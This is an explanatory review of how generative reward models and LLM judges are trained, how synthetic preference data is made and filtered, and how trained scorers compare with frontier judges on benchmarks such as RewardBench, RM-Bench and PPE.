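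The two rules differ once every score is on the right side. If the chosen scores are 8, 8, 8 and 9 and the rejected scores average 6, the 9 leads by 3 points and earns 1.4, while each 8 earns 1.2. This difference pushes the model towards the 9. The push ends once every score leads by more than 2 points, but it never ends under IRPM's preference rule.

Jian and colleagues also tried giving the same reward, 1.3, for any lead. With this reward, training of their 8-billion-parameter model collapsed in its later stages, which didn't happen with the two-step reward. They suggest that because even a tiny lead earned the full reward, the leads shrank until noise could reverse them.

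This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose training collapsed when they rewarded larger leads. Part of the conflict disappears because both successful rules give full reward for a limited lead. IRPM's best version requires an extra point for strong preferences, and PaTaRM's reward stops rising after 2 points. But the constant reward is harder to explain. If GRPO normalises the groups in the same way, a constant reward produces the same advantages as IRPM's mean rule with no margin, and Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that way without a collapse. So the reward rule can't be the whole cause. The projects also used different data, prompts and starting points, any of which might matter.

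One such difference is the rubric. PaTaRM starts from a fixed rubric for each type of task, such as usefulness for chat, and the model adds criteria for each response, so two responses to the same request can face different criteria. Jian and colleagues show this with two answers about cleaning a showerhead. The model scored the better answer 8.3 for usefulness, simplicity and safety. It scored the worse one 4.8 for the same three qualities plus comprehensiveness, which it scored 4. The extra criterion made little difference here, but it could decide which of two closely matched responses scores higher.

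PaTaRM also begins with supervised fine-tuning, on judgements by a larger Qwen model that scored the chosen response more than 2 points above the rejected one. This stage contributed surprisingly little accuracy:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RewardBench | 78.1% | 78.3% | 84.3% |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 71.0% | 66.4% | 78.7% |
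| 14B, RewardBench | 81.9% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
| 14B, RM-Bench | 73.2% | 67.2% | 80.3% |

Jian and colleagues write that they meant this stage to teach the format, not to add ability. IRPM skips the stage, and its 8-billion-parameter model reached similar final results of 85.7% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench. Learning from the order of scores therefore seems to depend very little on seeing example judgements first.

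Like Liu and colleagues, Jian and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their model, PaTaRM, with Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data. The Bradley–Terry models scored higher on RewardBench, by 2.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.7 at 14 billion, but lower on RM-Bench, by 8.4 and 9.4. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the smaller Bradley–Terry model got 56.2% and PaTaRM got 74.7%. The Bradley–Terry models had apparently learned to rely more on style than PaTaRM had.

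PaTaRM also coped better with wrong labels. When Jian and colleagues flipped half the labels at random, the Bradley–Terry model fell to chance, and a pairwise generative model fell from 81.4% to 49.9% on RewardBench. PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then recovered. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so the recovery must reflect abilities the model already had rather than anything it learned from the flipped labels. Jian and colleagues credit the averaging over several judgements, which makes each update less noisy.

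### Why the scale can drift

None of these comparison rules fixes the level of the scores. Subtracting 3 from all eight scores in the example would leave every reward under IRPM, J1 and PaTaRM unchanged. Only the scoring instructions in the prompt and the penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the level from drifting.

Jian and colleagues tracked average scores on RewardBench during training, and the scale did move.

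| Model | Response | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM 8B | Chosen | 7.77 | 6.66 |
| PaTaRM 8B | Rejected | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| PaTaRM 14B | Chosen | 7.91 | 6.74 |
| PaTaRM 14B | Rejected | 4.38 | 2.58 |

They present this as evidence that the model doesn't widen the gap by raising its scores without limit. It doesn't, but its scores did fall, and by different amounts for good and bad responses. A cut-off of 7 would have kept many of the chosen responses at the start of training and probably far fewer at the end, even though the model had become more accurate. A developer who relies on a fixed cut-off would have to recheck it after any further training.

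### Training specialists and combining them

If the reward depends only on the final order, GRPO also gives a careful critique and a careless one equal credit when both reach the right order. When the comparisons come from different fields, training on one field can undo what the model learned from another.

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan et al., 2026) measured this interference in a 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge, which writes a critique and names the better response but gives no scores. Training on math comparisons raised its accuracy on RewardBench's math questions from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code and safety comparisons to the training data raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered math accuracy to 92.6%.

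Their solution has two stages. They first train three specialists with GRPO, one each for math, code and safety. They then distil the specialists into a single student that starts from the same base model. In ordinary distillation a student imitates text that its teacher wrote. Here the student writes its own judgement, and the specialist for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

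$$a = \log q - \log p$$

where $q$ is the specialist's probability for the token and $p$ is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave 0.5 and the specialist gives 0.05, the signal is −2.30. A clipping rule limits extreme values. The student therefore gets a correction at every step of its critique, even when the final verdict is right.

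Math judgements were long enough to make up 63% of all tokens, so Su and colleagues weight the fields to give each a set share of the training signal. Without the weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for code and 2.5 for safety and barely changed for math. They also give each specialist a list of criteria, which the student has to learn to apply without seeing it. This added 1.7 points on average but made judgements about a quarter longer.

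The combined model performed almost as well as the specialist models. The table shows results for the models trained from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged over the relevant fields in each benchmark.

| Model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, mixed reinforcement learning | 78.7% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| RM-OPD | 81.3% | 91.6% | 73.1% |
| Three specialists, each in its own field | 81.3% | 91.7% | 75.4% |

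RM-OPD needs three specialist training runs before distillation begins, so some of its lead over mixed training may come from extra compute. The distillation step doesn't depend on comparing two responses, so a developer could in principle train pointwise specialists with IRPM's mean rule and combine them in the same way, but Su and colleagues tested only pairwise judges. The pointwise specialists' scales could also drift separately, so a 7 from the math specialist might not mean the same as a 7 from the safety specialist.

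## How is synthetic preference data made, and how good is it?

Besides the prompt, a training example for a generative reward model can include responses, a label that marks the better one, and a written judgement that arrives at that label. Developers use language models to supply any combination of these. For example, people might compare two poems that a model wrote, or a model might write the poems, pick the better one and explain the choice. Synthetic responses may have faults that ordinary responses rarely have, a synthetic label may be wrong, and a synthetic judgement may give a bad reason for a correct label.

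### Asking a model which response is better

The simplest method keeps ordinary responses and replaces only the human annotator. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 64,000 prompts, has four responses to each prompt, all scored by GPT-4. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024, *RMBoost*) turned these scores into preference pairs by taking the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt and keeping the pair if the scores differed by at least 1.5. For example, four poems with scores of 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 5 give one pair, the 8.5 and the 5, while scores of 7.5, 7, 7 and 6.5 give none. About two-thirds of the prompts produced a pair. The rule removes the close calls, which a labeller is most likely to get wrong, but this leaves few of them for training the scorer.

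Developers can also label synthetic preference pairs with known answers, programs or scalar reward models instead of an LLM judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose post-training data was more than 98% synthetic, with only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Where possible, NVIDIA chose the better response by using a known answer or a program that could check responses. For other prompts, it first used an LLM judge, showing it each pair in both orders and keeping the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later switched to a scalar reward model trained on 10,000 of the human-annotated examples. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%.

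That gap is mostly due to the weakness of this particular judge. NVIDIA doesn't name it, and its score of 54% is barely better than guessing. The same report lists scores of 60% to 81% on these pairs for versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The reward model would still have beaten the best of them, but by about 6 points instead of 33.

Keeping only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree would not have made the weak judge's labels reliable either. If each verdict is right 54% of the time, independently of the other, both are right for 29% of pairs and both are wrong for 21%, so only 58% of the remaining labels are correct. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the same filter raises label accuracy to 90%. In practice the two verdicts are unlikely to be independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

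### Choosing the label first

A developer can have a model deliberately write a worse response, rather than comparing two finished ones. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the instruction. Suppose the instruction asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The poem a model writes becomes the chosen response. The model then sees the instruction and the poem, and writes a closely related instruction, perhaps for a poem about a goldfish that learns patience, along with a good answer to it. This second poem becomes the rejected response to the original instruction because it answers a different request, though it may be just as well written.

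Wang and colleagues also tried simply asking the model for a bad response. The judge trained on that data reached 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% with altered instructions. A deliberately bad response probably has obvious faults, while a good answer to a slightly different question forces the judge to check what the user asked for.

RMBoost gives developers more control over what is wrong with the worse response. A model writes one response, and the developer picks a label for the next one, "more preferred" or "less preferred". The model then rewrites its first response to fit that label, guided by a list of aspects such as accuracy, coverage and relevance. It can make a summary worse, for instance, by leaving out a key point and adding a factual error. Naming the aspects improved results on a question-answering dataset, where one reward model reached 68.0% accuracy with RMBoost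 data added to its original training pairs. When the prompt asked only for a "good" or "bad" response, the reward model reached 63.7%, the same as with no synthetic data.

Choosing the label first avoids many wrong labels but produces less natural responses. Shen and colleagues put both problems on the same scale. They show that training on synthetic data amounts to training on real data in which each example has the weight

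$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\text{real}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $l$ is the label. If $\beta$ were 1 for every example, synthetic data would be as good as real data.

Suppose 95% of people would prefer the first of two poems, but an LLM judge picks the second 20% of the time. The wrong label has a weight of 0.20/0.05, or 4, and the right label has a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. RMBoost should mostly avoid such labeling errors, but it changes which responses appear in the data. If an instruction to spoil the rhythm makes a clumsy poem ten times as likely as in ordinary sampling, that poem gets a weight of 10. The scorer's training data then contains far more broken rhythm than the responses it will score in use.

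Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches by training scalar reward models. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a small PaLM 2 model, on test pairs from three collections.

| Training pairs | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.3% | 90.6% | 71.5% |
| Labelled by an LLM judge | 57.8% | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| RMBoost | 64.1% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
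| Original and judge-labelled | 64.1% | 89.6% | 70.3% |
| Original and RMBoost | 75.0% | 93.8% | 72.7% |

Used alone, neither kind of synthetic data matched the original pairs, which had the advantage of coming from the same collections as the test pairs. Adding RMBoost data to the original pairs improved results on all three tests, while adding judge-labelled data made them worse. Most of RMBoost's advantage on UltraFeedback and summaries seems to come from choosing the label first. RLCD, an older method that writes the two responses from contrasting prompts, did about as well on those two tests and fell behind only on question answering.

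Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new preference pairs without generating text, by adding small random changes to the numerical representations that a language model computes for existing responses. Their generator has only about 500,000 parameters and is 18 times faster than writing new responses. But the method suits only scalar reward models, because a generative reward model needs responses as text.

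### Wrong answers to problems with known solutions

For math problems, the preference label can come from an answer key. A model solves the same problem several times. A solution with the right final answer becomes the chosen response, and one with a wrong answer becomes the rejected response. The model isn't prompted to make mistakes, so its errors are natural ones.

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, combined this method with altered instructions to train a judge called EvalPlanner. They used 4,141 pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 17,588 pairs that Wang and colleagues had made from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Whitehouse and colleagues later trained J1 on the same synthetic pairs, about 22,000 in total.

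However, comparing a solution with an answer key checks only the final answer. A solution can reach the right number despite a faulty step, and a wrong solution can be sound until a single arithmetic mistake. In both cases, the label is correct about the answer but doesn't show where the error is.

### Writing judgements that reach the label

A label gives a verdict but no critique, so developers usually get critiques for training by sampling judgements from a model and filtering them by verdict, as Liu and colleagues did for DeepSeek-GRM. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements for each pair, removed the wrong ones, and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. They trained the model on these judgements, used the improved model to write new ones, and repeated the process, restarting from the original model each time.

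This filter keeps nearly every pair, because the judge needs to reach the right verdict only once in 15 attempts. A judge that guesses at random will almost certainly do that, and even one that is wrong 80% of the time will do it for 96% of pairs. The pairs kept therefore include some that the judge got right by luck, with critiques that explain nothing.

Saha and colleagues sampled more broadly. Their model writes an evaluation plan from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses, and then follows it to judge the pair. Each pair gets 40 judgements, from five plans carried out eight times each, with the responses in one order half the time and reversed the other half. In one example, the task is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a text about a French pub called The Phoenix. One response gives only those two facts, and the other adds the location and price range. The model's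 plan includes a check for extra information, and it correctly prefers the shorter response. It also faults both responses for leaving out the word "French", which is a doubtful complaint but didn't affect the verdict.

The incorrect judgements are useful for training too. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge called Con-J from human preference labels and synthetic judgements. They sampled eight judgements for each pair of responses, matched correct judgements with incorrect ones, and trained the model to make the correct judgement more likely relative to the incorrect one. When all eight samples gave the same verdict, there was nothing to match, so they also used hinted sampling, in which the prompt names first one response and then the other as the better one. This gives a contrasting pair of judgements for any prompt.

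| Judgements used in training | Text creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Correct ones only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Correct and incorrect, without hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Correct and incorrect, with hints | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Hints added 11 points to Con-J's score on text creation, far more than the 0.8 points that hinted judgements added for DeepSeek-GRM. This is probably because Con-J needs a wrong judgement to pair with every right one.

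Judgements selected by their verdicts can still contain bad reasoning. In one of Con-J's test problems, soldiers have to lay a 2,000-metre line. They lay 350 metres a day for three days, and the task is to find how much they must lay on each of the remaining two. One response makes a subtraction error and gives 700 metres, while the other correctly gives 475. Con-J picked the right response, but its critique called both accurate. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep this judgement. GPT-4o's ratings of Con-J's critiques suggest that the problem grows with training. As Con-J was trained on more data, GPT-4o rated its critiques as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts.

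### One pair from instruction to training record

Wang and colleagues print one example in full, which shows how the steps fit together and how they can fail. The instruction is a user's request for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000".

A model first writes the chosen response, which gives a formula, divides 4,200 by 12,000 to get 0.35, and reports a percentage difference of about 35%. The model then alters the instruction, presumably to ask for the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200, and its answer becomes the rejected response. That response shows the same working but calls the 35% a "percentage increase". The program records which response was chosen and puts the two in random order, in this case with the chosen response first, as response A.

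The judge then writes its critique. It finds no errors in either response and rates each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Both get 5 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula. For understanding the context, A gets 4 and B gets 3, because the judge considers "percentage difference" the more specific term. The judge picks A, which matches the label, so the judgement passes the filter. The finished training example has the judging instructions, the user's request and the two responses as input, and the critique and verdict as the text the model learns to write.

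But both answers are correct, and "percentage increase" is arguably the clearer phrase. The altered instruction was so close to the original that a good answer to one would also suit the other. The label records a difference in quality that isn't there, and the critique describes a made-up one. A model trained on many such records could learn to find fault where there is none.

### Synthetic labels compared with human ones

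Wang and colleagues also ran their method on HelpSteer2, the human-annotated data that NVIDIA used. The judgements were still synthetic, but the labels came from people's ratings. Both judges started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 75.4% on RewardBench before training.

| RewardBench section | Synthetic pairs | Human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, first round | 83.9% | 85.6% |
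| Overall, last round | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| Chat, last round | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Hard chat, last round | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| Safety, last round | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning, last round | 81.0% | 85.1% |

The judge trained on human labels scored higher after one round, but the judge trained on synthetic pairs overtook it after further rounds. Its final lead comes entirely from RewardBench's hard chat section. Without that section, the judge trained on human labels averages 90.3% and the one trained on synthetic pairs averages 89.7%. The section includes off-topic answers of the kind the altered-instruction method produces, so the synthetic pairs may have taught a real skill, but RewardBench was an unusually favourable test of it. There were also more synthetic pairs, since the method started from about 20,600 instructions, while HelpSteer2, the human-labelled set, has about 10,000 pairs.

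Tests based on people's preferences show smaller gains. After five rounds of training on synthetic pairs, the judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench had risen only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

J1's larger model shows a similar pattern on PPE. Training on synthetic pairs raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions with checkable answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its accuracy on human votes only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 4 points on both. The larger model may have had little room to improve on such noisy votes, or training on pairs with a clear mistake in one response may not help a model much in judging taste. J1 scored 69.6% overall on PPE after training on 22,000 pairs, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2% after training on 237,000 examples. Whitehouse and colleagues point out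 this difference, but it shows little about the data because the Llama model behind J1 already scored 65.8% before J1's training.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method, has the reward model label its own training pairs. The model judges each pair eight times, and each judgement counts as −1 if the model picks the first response and +1 if it picks the second. The method adds the average of these values to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. Suppose the model picks the second response in five judgements and the first in three, for an average of +0.25. If the earlier labels were −1, −1 and +1, their average is −0.33 and the total is −0.08. The new label is therefore −1, for the first response, even though the model picked the second in most of the current judgements.

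Liang and colleagues trained models on pairs from HelpSteer3 with different sources of labels and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote of the model's judgements | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Votes combined with earlier labels | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| The same, with a reward for consistent critiques | 71.0% | 73.5% |

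The full method (last row) beat human labels by about 1 point at both model sizes, but part of that lead came from a small bonus for critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. The models trained on human labels got no such bonus. When only the labels differed, the self-made labels were 0.5 points better for the smaller model and 0.3 points worse for the larger, which is close to a tie.

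Before training, Liang and colleagues used human labels to filter the data, removing every example on which all eight of the model's outputs matched the label. A developer without human labels therefore couldn't repeat the experiment exactly. They describe SynPref-40M, the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025), as another mixture of human and model work, in which initial human annotations guide language models that curate preference data automatically.

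### Filtering the data

Some filters remove pairs whose labels look doubtful. RMBoost can use an LLM judge to check each finished pair, but skipping this check lowered performance by at most 1.2 points on the three datasets. This makes sense because RMBoost sets the label first, so fewer labels should be wrong.

The choice of prompts can matter more. Wang and colleagues made altered-instruction pairs from reasoning and coding requests in WildChat. A judge trained on the reasoning pairs scored 83.5% on RewardBench, while one trained on the coding pairs scored 79.4%.

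A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from correct labels. If the better response is nearly always the longer one, for example, the model may learn to prefer length. To filter out examples that encourage this, Lee and colleagues, who developed LatentRM, described each prompt and each response with 220 simple measurements of the text. They split their 80,000 examples into two halves, trained four small neural networks on the measurements from each half, and tested those networks on the other half. The networks never saw the text itself, so when they easily predicted which response was preferred, a shallow pattern was probably enough to identify it. Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that the networks predicted best.

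The filter removes useful patterns as well as misleading ones. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and the filter would still discard that example. The filtering also affected the test, because Lee and colleagues took their held-out examples from the filtered data. A reward model that relied on length would have done better on the unfiltered examples, so LatentRM's advantage over the plain scalar model on that test may be larger than on ordinary data.

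### Does the student inherit the labeller's errors?

The main objection to synthetic data is that a model trained on another model's verdicts will learn that model's mistakes. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to models that judge their own responses. The judge and the writer have the same weights, so they are likely to share biases, which training amplifies.

Labelling errors do more damage when they form a pattern. Suppose a labeller picks the worse of two poems 20% of the time, at random. A Bradley–Terry model trained on enough of its labels learns to give the better poem a probability of 0.8. The gap between the scores is too small, at about 1.4 points, but the better poem still scores higher. If the labeller instead goes wrong whenever the worse poem is longer, the model can fit the labels better by learning to reward length, and more data from the same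 labeller would reinforce this error.

Some results fit the objection. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, adding judge-labelled pairs made the reward model worse on all three tests, though random errors alone might also explain this. The ConsistRM results are clearer evidence of the risk of self-labelling. When Liang and colleagues removed the earlier labels from the method and relied on the model's current votes, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4%, slightly below its score with no training. A unanimous vote can be wrong because eight judgements from one model tend to share the same mistakes.

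A critique may contain errors even when its verdict is correct. Wang and colleagues took responses written by a Mixtral model and had either Mixtral or Llama write the judgements, keeping only those with the correct verdict. The judge trained on Mixtral's judgements scored 83.9% on RewardBench, and the one trained on Llama's scored 80.0%. Nearly all of the gap came from safety, where the first judge scored 85.7% and the second 72.8%. But a judge trained on responses and judgements both written by Llama did well on safety, so the cause isn't simply that Llama writes bad safety critiques.

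However, students often do better than their teachers. In Wang and colleagues' method, each new judge learned from judgements written by the previous judge, and accuracy rose in every round. The extra information came from the labels, which didn't depend on the judge's opinion. NVIDIA also reports that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". It used a Mixtral model to write training data for an early version of Nemotron-4, which then outperformed Mixtral. This is weak evidence about scorers, because the student was built on a stronger base model and was learning to answer, not to judge.

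Outside information can also correct a labeller. Anyprefer lets its judge search the web and consult a separate reward model before it ranks five responses, and a further check sends poor pairs back for another attempt. For text tasks, however, GPT-4o does both the judging and the checking, so an error it makes consistently could pass both stages. Zhou and colleagues made this data to train policies and didn't train a scorer on it.

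Ye and colleagues came closest to a direct test by planting a bias in math data and measuring how much of it the judges learned. In a growing share of the training pairs, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer in a conversational style and the wrong one in a formal style, or pad the correct answer with a restatement of itself. The test pairs had the opposite bias. Con-J did better on these than a scalar model trained on the same data. Once the bias affected more than 20% of training pairs for style or 33% for length, Con-J also did better than a version of itself that gave verdicts without critiques. On unbiased test pairs, the two versions did about equally well. Writing a critique therefore seems to offer some protection against a bias in the data. However, every label in this experiment was correct, while a labeller who prefers long answers would also get some labels wrong.

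## How accurate are trained scorers beside strong LLM judges?

Small models trained to judge often match much larger LLM judges on familiar benchmarks, and they do best on safety and on spotting off-topic answers. Frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models of their time, cost far more per verdict but are usually better at judging difficult math, responses to long lists of instructions, and records of what an AI agent did on a computer.

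In April 2025, trained scorers and strong LLM judges were about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE. GPT-4o got 71.3%, NVIDIA's scalar model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward got 70.5%, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B got 69.9%. GPT-4o's lead came from RMB, where it was 4 to 5 points ahead of both. On the other three tests, Nemotron averaged 70.7%, GPT-4o 70.5% and DeepSeek-GRM 70.2%. An LLM judge supplied RMB's labels, so GPT-4o's advantage there may partly reflect similarity between its judgments and that judge's.

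Accuracy varies widely between tests, which the averages don't show. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, 7 points more than GPT-4o. On PPE's human votes, it scored 56.6%, while GPT-4o scored 67.1%. A developer who chose between them by RewardBench alone would have picked the Skywork model, even though it predicted real users' preferences little better than guessing.

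Later in 2025, a small scalar model outscored the frontier models on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues report 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 and 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best frontier judge.

Frontier models did better than trained scorers on two benchmarks from 2026. On IF-RewardBench, where judges rank responses by how well they follow instructions, Wen and colleagues found that every trained reward model scored far below the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first.

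Results in the table are comparable only within the same benchmark. Those for IF-RewardBench are rank correlations, on which guessing scores 0.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Size | Scoring form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE | April 2025 | GPT-4o | Undisclosed | LLM judge, published scores | 71.3% |
| | | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | Scalar, pointwise | 70.5% |
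| | | DeepSeek-GRM | 27B | Generative, pointwise scores, responses read together | 69.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | Scalar, pointwise | 84.1% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | LLM judge, ratings or best of four | 79.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 4 | Undisclosed | LLM judge, ratings or best of four | 76.5% |
| RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and PPE | 2026 | J1-32B | 32B | Generative, pairwise | 81.8% |
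| | | IRPM-32B | 32B | Generative, pointwise | 77.2% |
| | | Qwen3-32B | 32B | LLM judge, pointwise | 73.8% |
| IF-RewardBench, without a checklist | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Undisclosed | LLM judge, pairwise | 0.513 |
| | | GPT-5-mini | Undisclosed | LLM judge, pairwise | 0.456 |
| | | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | Scalar, pointwise | 0.133 |
| | | Qwen3-32B | 32B | LLM judge, pairwise | 0.129 |
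| | | RM-R1 | 32B | Generative, pairwise | 0.052 |
| OSReward | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Undisclosed | LLM judge, pass or fail | 89.7% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | Undisclosed | LLM judge, pass or fail | 89.5% |
| | | OS-Shepherd-35B | 35B | Generative, pass or fail | 85.6% |
| | | Qwen3-VL-30B | 30B | LLM judge, pass or fail | 69.4% |
| JudgeBench | October 2026 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8B | Scalar, pointwise | 76.4% |
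| | | Qwen3-32B | 32B | LLM judge, pairwise, short answers | 61.5% |

The RewardBench 2 rows compare Skywork's model with the frontier models of mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Trained and untrained models of the same size

Testing the same model before and after training is the clearest way to measure what training adds. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 this way, using the same prompts. IRPM training raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 69.0% to 74.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 72.7% to 76.7% for the 14-billion one, and from 73.8% to 77.2% for the 32-billion one. The gain was smaller for larger models, so training might add even less to a frontier model, though three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that.

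Their gain with Llama-3.1-8B was much larger, from 40.1% to 64.8%, but the starting figure looks wrong because random guessing would get about 50%. The untrained model was probably giving many unusable scores. On PPE's questions with checkable answers, Song and colleagues report 37.7% for this model before training and 54.9% after. Whitehouse and colleagues got about 55% from the same untrained model with a different scoring prompt, if ties get half credit, so a better prompt apparently raised accuracy on that test about as much as training did.

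Some of what looks like judging skill may also be general reasoning skill. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with a version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, but had no special training as a judge. All the models in this table compared pairs of responses. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a small test of checking several requirements at once, a verdict counts only if it is right whichever response comes first.

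| Model | PPE, human votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9% | 85.4% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| The same, with general reasoning training | 66.1% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 54.6% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 68.0% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

General reasoning training alone raised the RM-Bench score by 11 points, compared with 13 for J1. But it helped little on RewardBench or FollowBenchEval and lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, so J1's training taught something beyond reasoning. That probably included consistency, since J1 was trained on each pair in both orders.

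Training can help most when the judge has to learn a particular taste. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They then treated this model's verdicts as correct and trained smaller models on them. A 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the larger model on 60.0% of pairs before training and on 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

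Imitation helped the small judge much less. Training on its own successful reasoning raised agreement only to 60.7%, and training on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B raised it to 64.7%. Qwen3-32B presumably hadn't learned the gold judge's preferences, so the small judge could learn little about them from its reasoning.

However, the gold judge matched Reddit's votes on only 79% of held-out pairs, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of agreement with readers. If the two judges' errors were independent, the small judge's agreement with the votes would have risen by 13 points, from about 56% to 69%, compared with its 23-point gain in agreement with the gold judge.

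### Small trained models and large untrained ones

A trained scorer can beat an LLM judge four times its size. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 with Qwen3-32B. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97.6% on RewardBench, against 86.8% for Qwen3-32B, and 92.3% on RM-Bench, against 72.6%. It also led by 15 points on JudgeBench.

The test put Qwen3 at a disadvantage, though, because it allowed only 64 tokens per answer, which left almost no room for reasoning. Reasoning usually helps an LLM judge. When Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off on IF-RewardBench, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation fell from 0.129 to 0.106. The larger GLM-4.6, which used a checklist, fell from 0.422 to 0.284. In Song and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3-32B could reason, the 8-billion-parameter IRPM model scored only slightly higher, at 74.9% compared with 73.8%.

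J1-Llama-70B scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, on RewardBench but lower on the other tests in the table above. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 is better on tasks without checkable answers. This seems true of RewardBench's hard chat and safety questions, where J1 leads, but not of chat in general, because R1 was better at predicting PPE's human votes, which have no checkable answers either.

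J1-32B, a later version built on Qwen3-32B, did better than R1 on most of these tests. It averaged 81.8% over the four benchmarks that Song and colleagues use, compared with 80.1% for R1's published results. Most of the catching up with R1 came from the newer base model. Song and colleagues report that training improved J1 by 2.6 points, so Qwen3-32B must have averaged about 79.2% at comparing pairs with no judge training. That is higher than the 76.4% average of J1-Llama-70B, a trained judge more than twice its size from an older model family. A trained judge's advantage may not last long, so it is worth testing the judge against each new general-purpose model.

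### Scoring one response or comparing two

J1-32B, which compares pairs of responses, is 81.8% accurate, while IRPM-32B, which scores responses one at a time, is 77.2% accurate. Most of this 4.6-point gap existed before either model was trained as a judge. Untrained, Qwen3-32B averaged about 79.2% when it compared pairs and 73.8% when it scored single responses, a gap of 5.4 points. Seeing both responses at once makes the task easier, and neither training method changed that advantage much.

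More than half of J1's total lead over IRPM comes from RM-Bench, where J1 scored 90.3% and IRPM 79.6%. On JudgeBench, J1 would be slightly ahead if IRPM got no credit for ties. IRPM's reported score is higher, at 74.6% to J1's 71.4%, but it includes half credit for ties, while J1 had to be right in both orders of the two responses.

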